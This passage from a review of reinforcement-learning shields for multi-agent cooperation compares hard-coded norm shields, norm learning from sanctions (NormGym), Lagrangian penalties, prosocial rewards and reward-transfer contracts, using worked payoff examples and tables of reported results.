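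Alcaraz calls such behaviour norm avoidance. Roughly, an agent avoids a norm if it creates an exception to the norm and then uses it, although it could have reached its goal without doing so. As a human example, Alcaraz mentions the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which some observers attributed partly to people wanting an excuse to go outside. Because the definition depends on what else the agent could have done, a temporal formula about the agent's actual behaviour can't capture it.

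As a remedy, Alcaraz has the agent estimate how likely each action is to trigger an exception. An agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than necessary. The agent's first priority is to avoid violations, its second is to avoid using exceptions it is responsible for, and its last is to maximise reward. In six small test cases, an agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one, while three versions of this method did so in four, five and six. This is weak evidence, because Alcaraz designed the cases and decided which behaviour was correct, and he acknowledges that readers may disagree about one case.

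The method also doesn't cover agents that create exceptions for each other, which Alcaraz leaves for later work. Suppose players in a public goods game must contribute unless another player asks them to sit out. Two players could ask each other to sit out in every round, and both would comply with the norm without ever contributing.

### Learning the rules from behaviour

Writing these norms, exceptions and arguments by hand takes a lot of work. Alcaraz therefore proposes ARIA, an algorithm that learns the exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour and presents them as a graph of arguments that people can read. Other methods try to learn the norms themselves, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people or agents are trying to achieve from how they behave.

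Alcaraz raises several objections to Scheutz and Little's method for learning norms from observed behaviour. The method assumes that the people observed never break the norms. It also can't distinguish a norm from a convenience. Customers pay for what they take from a shop because a norm requires it, but people take the lift to the tenth floor because it's easier than the stairs.

The second problem is serious for cooperation. The unshielded agents in Chatterji and Acar's Stag Hunt nearly always hunted hare. A method that mistook their usual behaviour for a norm would learn "never hunt stag", and a shield built from that rule would keep the agents in the worse equilibrium.

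Sanctions provide better evidence, because they show which behaviour a group rejects. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can learn norms from sanctions. In each test, a newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where five to nine other agents follow a hidden norm. The newcomer has its own tasks, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. Any agent that breaks the norm receives a red X that everyone can see. The 50 norms are arbitrary so that models can't rely on what they already know. Some forbid a certain door or zone, while others prescribe a walking direction, the shape of a queue or the order in which people sit down.

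The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and writes down its current belief in words. It then does new tasks using its final belief, which it can no longer revise. Li and colleagues count a test as a success only if the newcomer completes its tasks without any violations. The table shows results in the place where the newcomer learned the norm.

| Newcomer | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
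| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Planning program, given the norm | 100% |

The human result covers only 25 of the norms and uses the best performance on each, so it shows that the tasks are possible but doesn't measure how well people usually do. Smaller models almost always failed.

The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed norm without a penalty, but gave up the belief only when it was penalized itself. Training a small model on similar problems raised its success rate on new norms from 0% to 13.7% at best, but the model still learned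 little from watching others.

The last two rows of the table show that GPT-5.6 Sol still failed in about one test in eleven when it was told the norm, while a program that planned its moves around the norm never failed. This suggests that telling a capable model a rule does not replace a mechanism that enforces it.

A shield could help enforce NormGym's norms, which are all safety properties because they classify each move as permitted or forbidden. But it would enforce a mistaken belief just as strictly. A shield built from GPT-5.6 Sol's belief about other groups would have kept the agent away from people it was free to approach, and the agent would still have received a perfect safety score.

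### Who should write the rules?

Anyone can read hand-written rules, such as those of Chatterji and Acar, to check what the shield will enforce, but the designer has to know in advance what good behaviour looks like. Learning the rules from data requires less of this knowledge, but the proof that a shield works then covers only the learned rule, which may differ from the norm people actually follow.

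Even a correct rule depends on correct information. In Alcaraz's taxi example, a parking space counts as nearby if a car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces. If a camera counts nine instead of ten, the taxi's exemption applies and stopping is allowed. A probabilistic logic shield can take this uncertainty into account:

```
0.8::parking_near.
excused :- taxi, \+parking_near.
unsafe :- act(stop), on_road, \+excused.
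safe :- \+unsafe.
```

If there is an 80% chance that a space is nearby, stopping has a safety of 0.2, so the shield makes stopping less likely without forbidding it. This shows that a probabilistic logic shield can express exceptions, but the shield still depends on an accurate estimate of that probability.

Researchers also disagree about who has the right to choose the norms. Neufeld and Bartocci's group ask whether engineers and machine ethicists should make this choice at all. They keep the norms separate from the learning agent so that others can replace the norms as social standards change. Alcaraz wants several stakeholders to contribute arguments without first having to agree on a single set of values. But somebody still has to decide who the stakeholders are and whose view prevails when the arguments are evenly matched. The taxi example includes the company and the police, but not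 passengers or pedestrians.

Leaving people out matters most when cooperation comes at their expense. Two shops that agree never to undercut each other are cooperating, but their customers pay higher prices. A shield with the rule "never undercut the other shop" would enforce this agreement as reliably as another shield enforces hunting stag, and both shops would have a perfect safety score.

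## What does obeying the constraint cost in reward, and would changing the reward do better?

For one agent in a fixed environment, a constraint can't raise the best possible return. An unshielded agent can follow every policy that a shielded agent can, so its best policy earns at least as much. A shielded agent may still earn more in practice, because it may learn faster and few agents find their best policy in the time they have.

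The argument fails in games because it holds the other players' behaviour fixed. In the two-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, unshielded players both defect and get 2 each. If only one of them has a shield that makes it cooperate, its reward drops to 1.5. If both have one, each gets 3. The players could have cooperated without shields, but each would have gained by defecting, and the shields remove that option.

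### When the rule costs reward, and when the shield does

Some rules conflict with the reward however well a shield enforces them. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a task in which an agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty for 40 steps. At each step, a packet leaves the buffer with probability 0.7, and the agent can refill it fast, adding a packet with probability 0.9, or slowly, adding one with probability 0.1. The rule allows at most 20 fast steps. An agent that used all 20 would add an average of 0.5 packets a step while 0.7 left, so the buffer would tend to run down. If the agent refilled fast at every step, the buffer would tend to fill.

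In another of its tasks, the rule slowed training instead. The shortest way to the goal led across lava, and each move had a 4% chance of going in a direction the agent hadn't chosen. The unshielded agent learned the direct route almost at once. The shielded agent took much longer to find a bridge, but its return reached about 1, the maximum.

A shield can also reduce reward by more than its rule requires. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tested a shield that relies on a simple backup controller. Before each step, the shield uses a learned model to predict whether, after the agent's chosen action, the backup controller could still return the system to a region known to be safe. If not, the backup controller takes over.

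The experiments compared this shield with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, which train an agent to keep its average violations below a limit. The table shows the return and, in brackets, the probability of staying safe at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200.0 (100%) | 200.0 (100%) | 188.0 (91%) |
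| Balance it while moving at a set speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Reach a target behind an obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Reach a target within a speed limit | 23.0 (100%) | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) |

The gap is largest in the second task. The rule alone probably doesn't explain it, because CPO earned five times as much as the shield and still kept the pole up 98% of the time. Another shield, which had an exact model of the cart, earned 65.1 with no violations, although it ran without the random disturbances that Goodall and Belardinelli's shield faced. If a backup controller can recover only from mild situations, the shield forbids everything riskier, including situations a better controller could have recovered from.

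Goodall and Belardinelli also tried the shield on a simulated robot that has to hop forward without falling. The shield intervened at every step. The robot earned 1,000, the full reward for staying upright, and nothing for moving forward.

Goodall and Belardinelli say the shield provides safety without reducing return. That holds for most of the ten tasks when the shield is compared only with methods that never broke the rule, but the second row shows how much this comparison leaves out. The shield also had a head start, because its backup controller and safe region were ready before training. It still allowed some violations early on, while its model was inaccurate.

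In the last row, PPO-Lagrangian broke the speed limit in practically every episode but earned no more reward. Frequent violations therefore don't always mean that obeying the constraint lowers reward, because sometimes the learner has just failed to learn the constraint.

A strict risk threshold lowers reward, much as a weak backup controller does. In the two-player Snake game, Könighofer and colleagues found that agents earned slightly less reward during training when the shield blocked every action with more than a 1% risk than when it allowed risks up to 50%. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the other snake time to finish eating its own.

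### Letting the agent spend its risk allowance

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to avoid needless strictness. The agent starts with a risk allowance equal to the total risk permitted. Each time it acts, it also chooses an allowance for every state it might reach next. The average of these allowances, weighted by each state's probability, must not exceed the agent's current allowance, and no state's allowance may be lower than the risk that is unavoidable from that state.

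This resolves the two-room example from Heck and colleagues, in which a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a fatal action, and the risk limit is 50%. Before the toss, the agent can assign an allowance of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, which averages 0.5. The shield then permits the fatal action only in the first room. An agent with the opposite plan can swap the allowances. The shields that Heck and colleagues studied had no access to the agent's plan, whereas here the agent commits to one in advance.

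If the calculated risks are exact, the best policy under this shield is also the best policy that meets the limit, so the shield doesn't reduce the best possible reward any more than the limit already does. It does make the learning problem larger, because the agent has to choose allowances as well as actions. In the experiments, the shielded agents stayed safe throughout training and learned only slightly more slowly than unshielded ones, except in the lava tasks. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraints, but neither earned a high reward in every task.

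### What a shielded agent gets to try

A shield also limits what the agent can find out. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), the shield's model comes from the agent's experience. The final version treats any action missing from the model as a violation. During training, this rule would prevent the agent from trying anything new, so the training version is more lenient.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) phases the shield in instead. In one environment, the shield was off for the first 20 episodes, on in every other episode until episode 30, and on in every episode after that. The agent gains early experience without the shield but is unprotected when it is least competent.

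In many tasks, though, a shield improves exploration by keeping the agent alive longer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) measured this with agents that moved at random. In an obstacle course, an unshielded agent crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. In a task where the agent had to evade a pursuer, the shield raised the chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to 8%. This difference matters at the start of training because an agent can learn from a reward only after receiving one.

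*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in small grid worlds. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward in worlds where it could slip into lava, but it kept having accidents. In worlds where an adversary hunted it, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low.

Some of the reported gains in learning speed come from shields that give the agent part of the solution as well as preventing harm. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, found that a shielded agent learned to balance a pole in 200 episodes, while an unshielded one hadn't after 500. Their shield forbids pushing the cart in the direction opposite to the pole's fall. Chatterji and Acar's strong rules for the grid world also gave away part of the solution, by directing the agents to walk to the stag.

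### Taking the shield away

Könighofer and colleagues' Snake experiments also show that an agent trained with a shield can do worse without it than an agent that never had one. In the version that rewarded risky play, an agent trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 games when playing without one, while an agent trained with a shield won only 698. Penalising blocked actions as well as shielding raised this to 776 at best. When every agent played with a shield, they all won between 906 and 925 games, so training with a shield made little difference as long as it stayed on.

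Politowicz and colleagues call this kind of dependence a "crutch". They saw it in agents that failed to learn the game *FlappyBird* when trained with their version of Alshiekh and colleagues' shield. But that version also credited each reward to the action the agent had chosen instead of the one the shield carried out, which alone could have caused the failure.

Removing the shield gradually may help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* compared switching the shield off suddenly with having it act less and less often. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged over six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

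| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Part of the difference during training is automatic, because a shield that is fading out still acts some of the time. The low number after training is more impressive, because it suggests that the agents learned to avoid danger themselves once they occasionally had to face it.

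These agents had a reason to learn this, because the forbidden states also brought a large negative reward. Agents in the Stag Hunt would also have a reason to learn, at least at first. Suppose each agent's base policy always hunts hare, and the shield makes it hunt stag in a share p of rounds. As long as p is above 0.6, an agent that tries both actions in the unshielded rounds will find that stag earns more. Its base policy then moves towards stag, and the designer can lower p further. If p falls below 0.6 before the base policies have changed, the agents go back to hunting hare.

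In the public goods game, agents would learn to defect as the shield was gradually removed, however slowly the designer lowered p, because defecting earns more in every unshielded round. If the shield can't stay on, the designer has to change the reward to sustain cooperation.

### Four ways to stop a player defecting

When the multiplier is 1.5, a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and 3.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets 1.5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A designer who wants both players to cooperate has at least four options.

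The simplest change to the reward is a fine for defecting. If the fine is x, defecting earns a reward of 3.5 − x against a partner that cooperates and 2 − x against one that defects. Cooperating is better in both cases if x is above 0.5. A fine of 0.4 would be worse than none, because both players would still defect and would get 1.6 each instead of 2.

The second option is to make each player care about the other. Suppose a player maximises its own payoff plus w times its partner's. Cooperating is then better if

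3 + 3w > 3.5 + 1.5w (when the partner cooperates)
1.5 + 3.5w > 2 + 2w (when the partner defects)

Both inequalities reduce to 1.5w > 0.5, so w must be above one third. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, where the two weights add up to 1, the weight on the partner must be above one quarter.

The third option adjusts the fine during training. A constrained Markov decision process has a cost signal as well as a reward, and the agent must maximise its return R while keeping its expected cost C at or below a limit d. A Lagrangian method turns this into a problem with a variable fine λ. The agent maximises

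R − λ(C − d)

and after each round of training, the algorithm updates the fine:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is the step size. The fine rises while violations are above the limit and falls when they are below it.

Suppose each defection has a cost of 1, the limit is one defection in ten rounds, and η is 0.01. While both players always defect, the fine rises by 0.009 per update, so it takes 56 updates to pass 0.5 and give them a reason to stop. Once they cooperate more than 90% of the time, the fine starts to fall, and below 0.5 they have a reason to defect again. The fine can therefore keep rising and falling. If it settles, each player defects in a tenth of the rounds and gets an average reward of 2.9.

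*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) summarises the main refinements. One method dampens the swings with a technique from industrial controllers that also accounts for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. CPO limits the size of each policy update and offers a safety guarantee for each one. Under mild conditions, replacing the constraint with the right penalty provably doesn't lower the best achievable value. But the right penalty doesn't always determine the right behaviour. In this game the right penalty is exactly 0.5, which makes a player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the penalty alone can't hold the player to one defection in ten.

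The fourth option is a strict shield. With it, both players cooperate from the first round, and the designer has no parameter to tune. With a soft shield in a social dilemma, the designer has to tune the size of a safety penalty too, because the shield works only with one.

Penalties for violations can take a lot of tuning. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 per violation. Higher penalties made the unshielded agents safer but never guaranteed safety. Ascari and colleagues tried six penalties for their comparison agents, and for the Lagrangian method they tested combinations of cost limits and step sizes. *ProSh* (2025) points out that Lagrangian methods move towards a safe policy but give no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the final policy.

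### What happens when the game changes

The fine and the weight both depend on the multiplier f. With two players and an endowment of 2, the fine must be above 2 − f and the weight above 2/f − 1.

| Multiplier | Fine needed | Weight needed | Each gets if both cooperate | Each gets if both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 2 |
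| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 3.6 | 2 |

A fine of 0.6 makes the players cooperate when the multiplier is 1.5, but not when it is 1.2 or 0.5. At 0.5, the fine's failure helps the players, because cooperating would halve their money. A strict shield with the rule "always cooperate" would force them to take that loss, because it enforces its rule even when the rule is bad. A fine lets an agent break a bad rule if it is willing to pay.

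A player that values its partner's payoff as much as its own has a w of 1, so it cooperates whenever f is above 1, which is exactly when the pot grows. In Chatterji and Acar's game, where the multiplier varies around an average of 1.5, two such players would earn 3.40 a round if they learned their best policies, compared with 3.00 for players who fully obeyed Chatterji and Acar's rule. The designer of the prosocial reward doesn't have to work out in advance when cooperation is worthwhile, because the players learn this from the payoffs.

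### Agents that reward each other

The reward can also come from the other players. Christoffersen and others have studied contracts that, unlike Adalat and colleagues' contracts, transfer reward between agents. Suppose two players agree that a defector must give t of its reward to a partner that cooperated. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3.5 − t instead of 3.5, and cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 + t instead of 1.5. If t is above 0.5, cooperating is better whether the partner cooperates or defects.

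This is the same threshold as for the fine, but the transfer doesn't reduce the pair's total reward. Each player also has a reason to sign, since the contract raises its reward from 2 to 3. If the multiplier were 0.5, a contract large enough to enforce cooperation would lower both rewards to 1, and the players would refuse it. Requiring consent therefore gives some protection against bad rules, but only to players who are asked to sign. The contract also needs someone to enforce the payments.

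Moral rewards, which Tennant and others have studied, add a bonus or penalty for conduct that the designer considers right or wrong. For example, a designer could penalise an agent for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. Unlike an ordinary fine, this penalty never applies in the public goods game if two agents both start by defecting, so they have no reason to stop if they look only one round ahead.

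A fixed incentive to cooperate becomes too small if the other rewards grow. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. In MATE, an existing method, agents send each other tokens of a fixed value, which must be at least 1 for cooperation to be the better choice. If all these rewards double, the dilemma is the same but the tokens must be worth at least 2.

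Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, automatically sets how much reward agents transfer to each other. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reported one. The reporting agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. If one player in the public goods game keeps defecting against a cooperator, the difference is 1.5 − 3.5 = −2, so the defector's reward drops to 1.5 and the cooperator's rises to 3.5. This is the same as a contract with a t of 2, but the transfer scales with the rewards if the designer changes their size.

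The experiments tested MATE and DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in games where agents collect coins or harvest apples, with 20 runs per setting. With constant rewards, the two methods achieved the most cooperation in the larger games. When the rewards changed during training, MATE lost much of its cooperation in all but one case and sometimes did worse than agents without any incentives. DRIVE was hardly affected, except for brief dips when the rewards came close to zero.

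A strict shield would also be unaffected, because its rule doesn't refer to the reward. DRIVE, however, depends on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply could penalise an agent that had done nothing wrong, and that if all the agents stopped replying, they would be back in the original dilemma.

### Prosocial agents and the division of work

A prosocial reward normally requires each agent to observe the others' rewards, which is unrealistic if the agents have different owners. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it saw the others do, to estimate their rewards. An agent that had earned 10 by leaving through a door would assume that another agent that did the same had also earned 10.

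They tested this in three games, with eight runs per setting. In Escape Room with five agents, at least three must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 each, so that any agents at the door can earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Ordinary PPO agents never learned to pull the lever and earned nothing. Agents that valued the others' average outcome reached 17, whether they observed the true rewards or estimated them. In one variant, the weight on the others' outcome was too low to make pulling the lever worthwhile by itself, and the agents reached only about half the best total.

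A group can have a high combined return while some of its agents do badly. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, which brings them no reward. The most productive prosocial agents had a combined return of 1,530, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Inequality-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, but their combined return was about 12% lower.

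The wrong social preference can also lower returns. In Commons Harvest, agents can fire a beam that reduces the target's reward by 50, and agents that dislike inequality have a reason to punish anyone who gets ahead. When such agents observed the true rewards, they almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and their combined return averaged −1,935.

Changing the reward therefore doesn't settle which agent will do the work, just as a joint rule doesn't settle which agent must contribute. Mohamed and colleagues tried to spread the burden in Escape Room by having agents keep a record of who had gained most in earlier episodes. The agents then shared the work at the lever more evenly, but their total reward fell to about a quarter of the maximum because they couldn't tell whose turn it was. If someone wrote a rota, a shield could enforce it directly.

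### Telling agents the norm

With language models, designers can also describe a norm in the prompt. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing. The first to cross gets a 50-point bonus. Both lose points for changing speed, and in a collision the pedestrian loses 150 points and the vehicle loses 100.

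One study derived three principles from 3,456 games between people: players should make the outcome predictable early, one side should claim priority while the other yields, and both should respect whichever side has the advantage. The study also tested five language models on thousands of moments from these games. Prompting the models to put avoiding a collision first reduced collisions but made them give way too often. With the three principles in the prompt, three models had a lower estimated risk of collision than people and still crossed first as often as people did.

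In live games with people, a smaller model trained to follow these principles scored nearly four times as much as the baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of people. The gain comes more from coordination than from sacrifice, because both players benefit from agreeing on who goes first. The game also shows a limit of prosocial rewards, since two players who cared mainly about each other would both wait.

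The cautious prompt had the same weakness as an overly strict shield. "Never collide" is a correct rule, but an agent can obey it by never crossing. A prompt also can't enforce a rule. In NormGym's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes broke a norm it had been told.

### Changing preferences or blocking actions

Rewards work best when the designer knows what outcome is good but can't list the actions that lead to it. An agent rewarded for its partner's payoff can respond to a multiplier the designer didn't foresee, and once it has learned to cooperate, it needs no extra component at run time. Like a shield, the added reward can be temporary in the Stag Hunt but must remain in a social dilemma for as long as the agents keep learning.

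The case for shields is strongest when a single violation is serious or the agent's preferences are unknown. Fines and social preferences act only through learning, so an agent usually has to defect before it learns not to. Even then, it may still defect if the designer gives the fine or social preference too little weight. A strict shield works whatever the agent has learned to prefer, but only if the agent's owner installs it.

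A designer can also combine a changed reward with a constraint. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* uses an adjustable penalty during training to teach a controller to keep a system stable, and a shield at run time to correct any command that would break the constraint. In a public goods game, a prosocial reward could replace the penalty, and the shield could enforce a rule about contributions. The shield would then seldom have to intervene, and removing it would matter less.

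We don't know whether this would work better than either method alone. Altmann and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues tested no shields, and Chatterji and Acar compared their shielded agents with unshielded ones trained on unchanged rewards. A fair test would train agents of each kind on the same social dilemma and record every defection during training and the final rewards. It would then rescale the payoffs, remove the shields and the added rewards, and let the agents keep learning.
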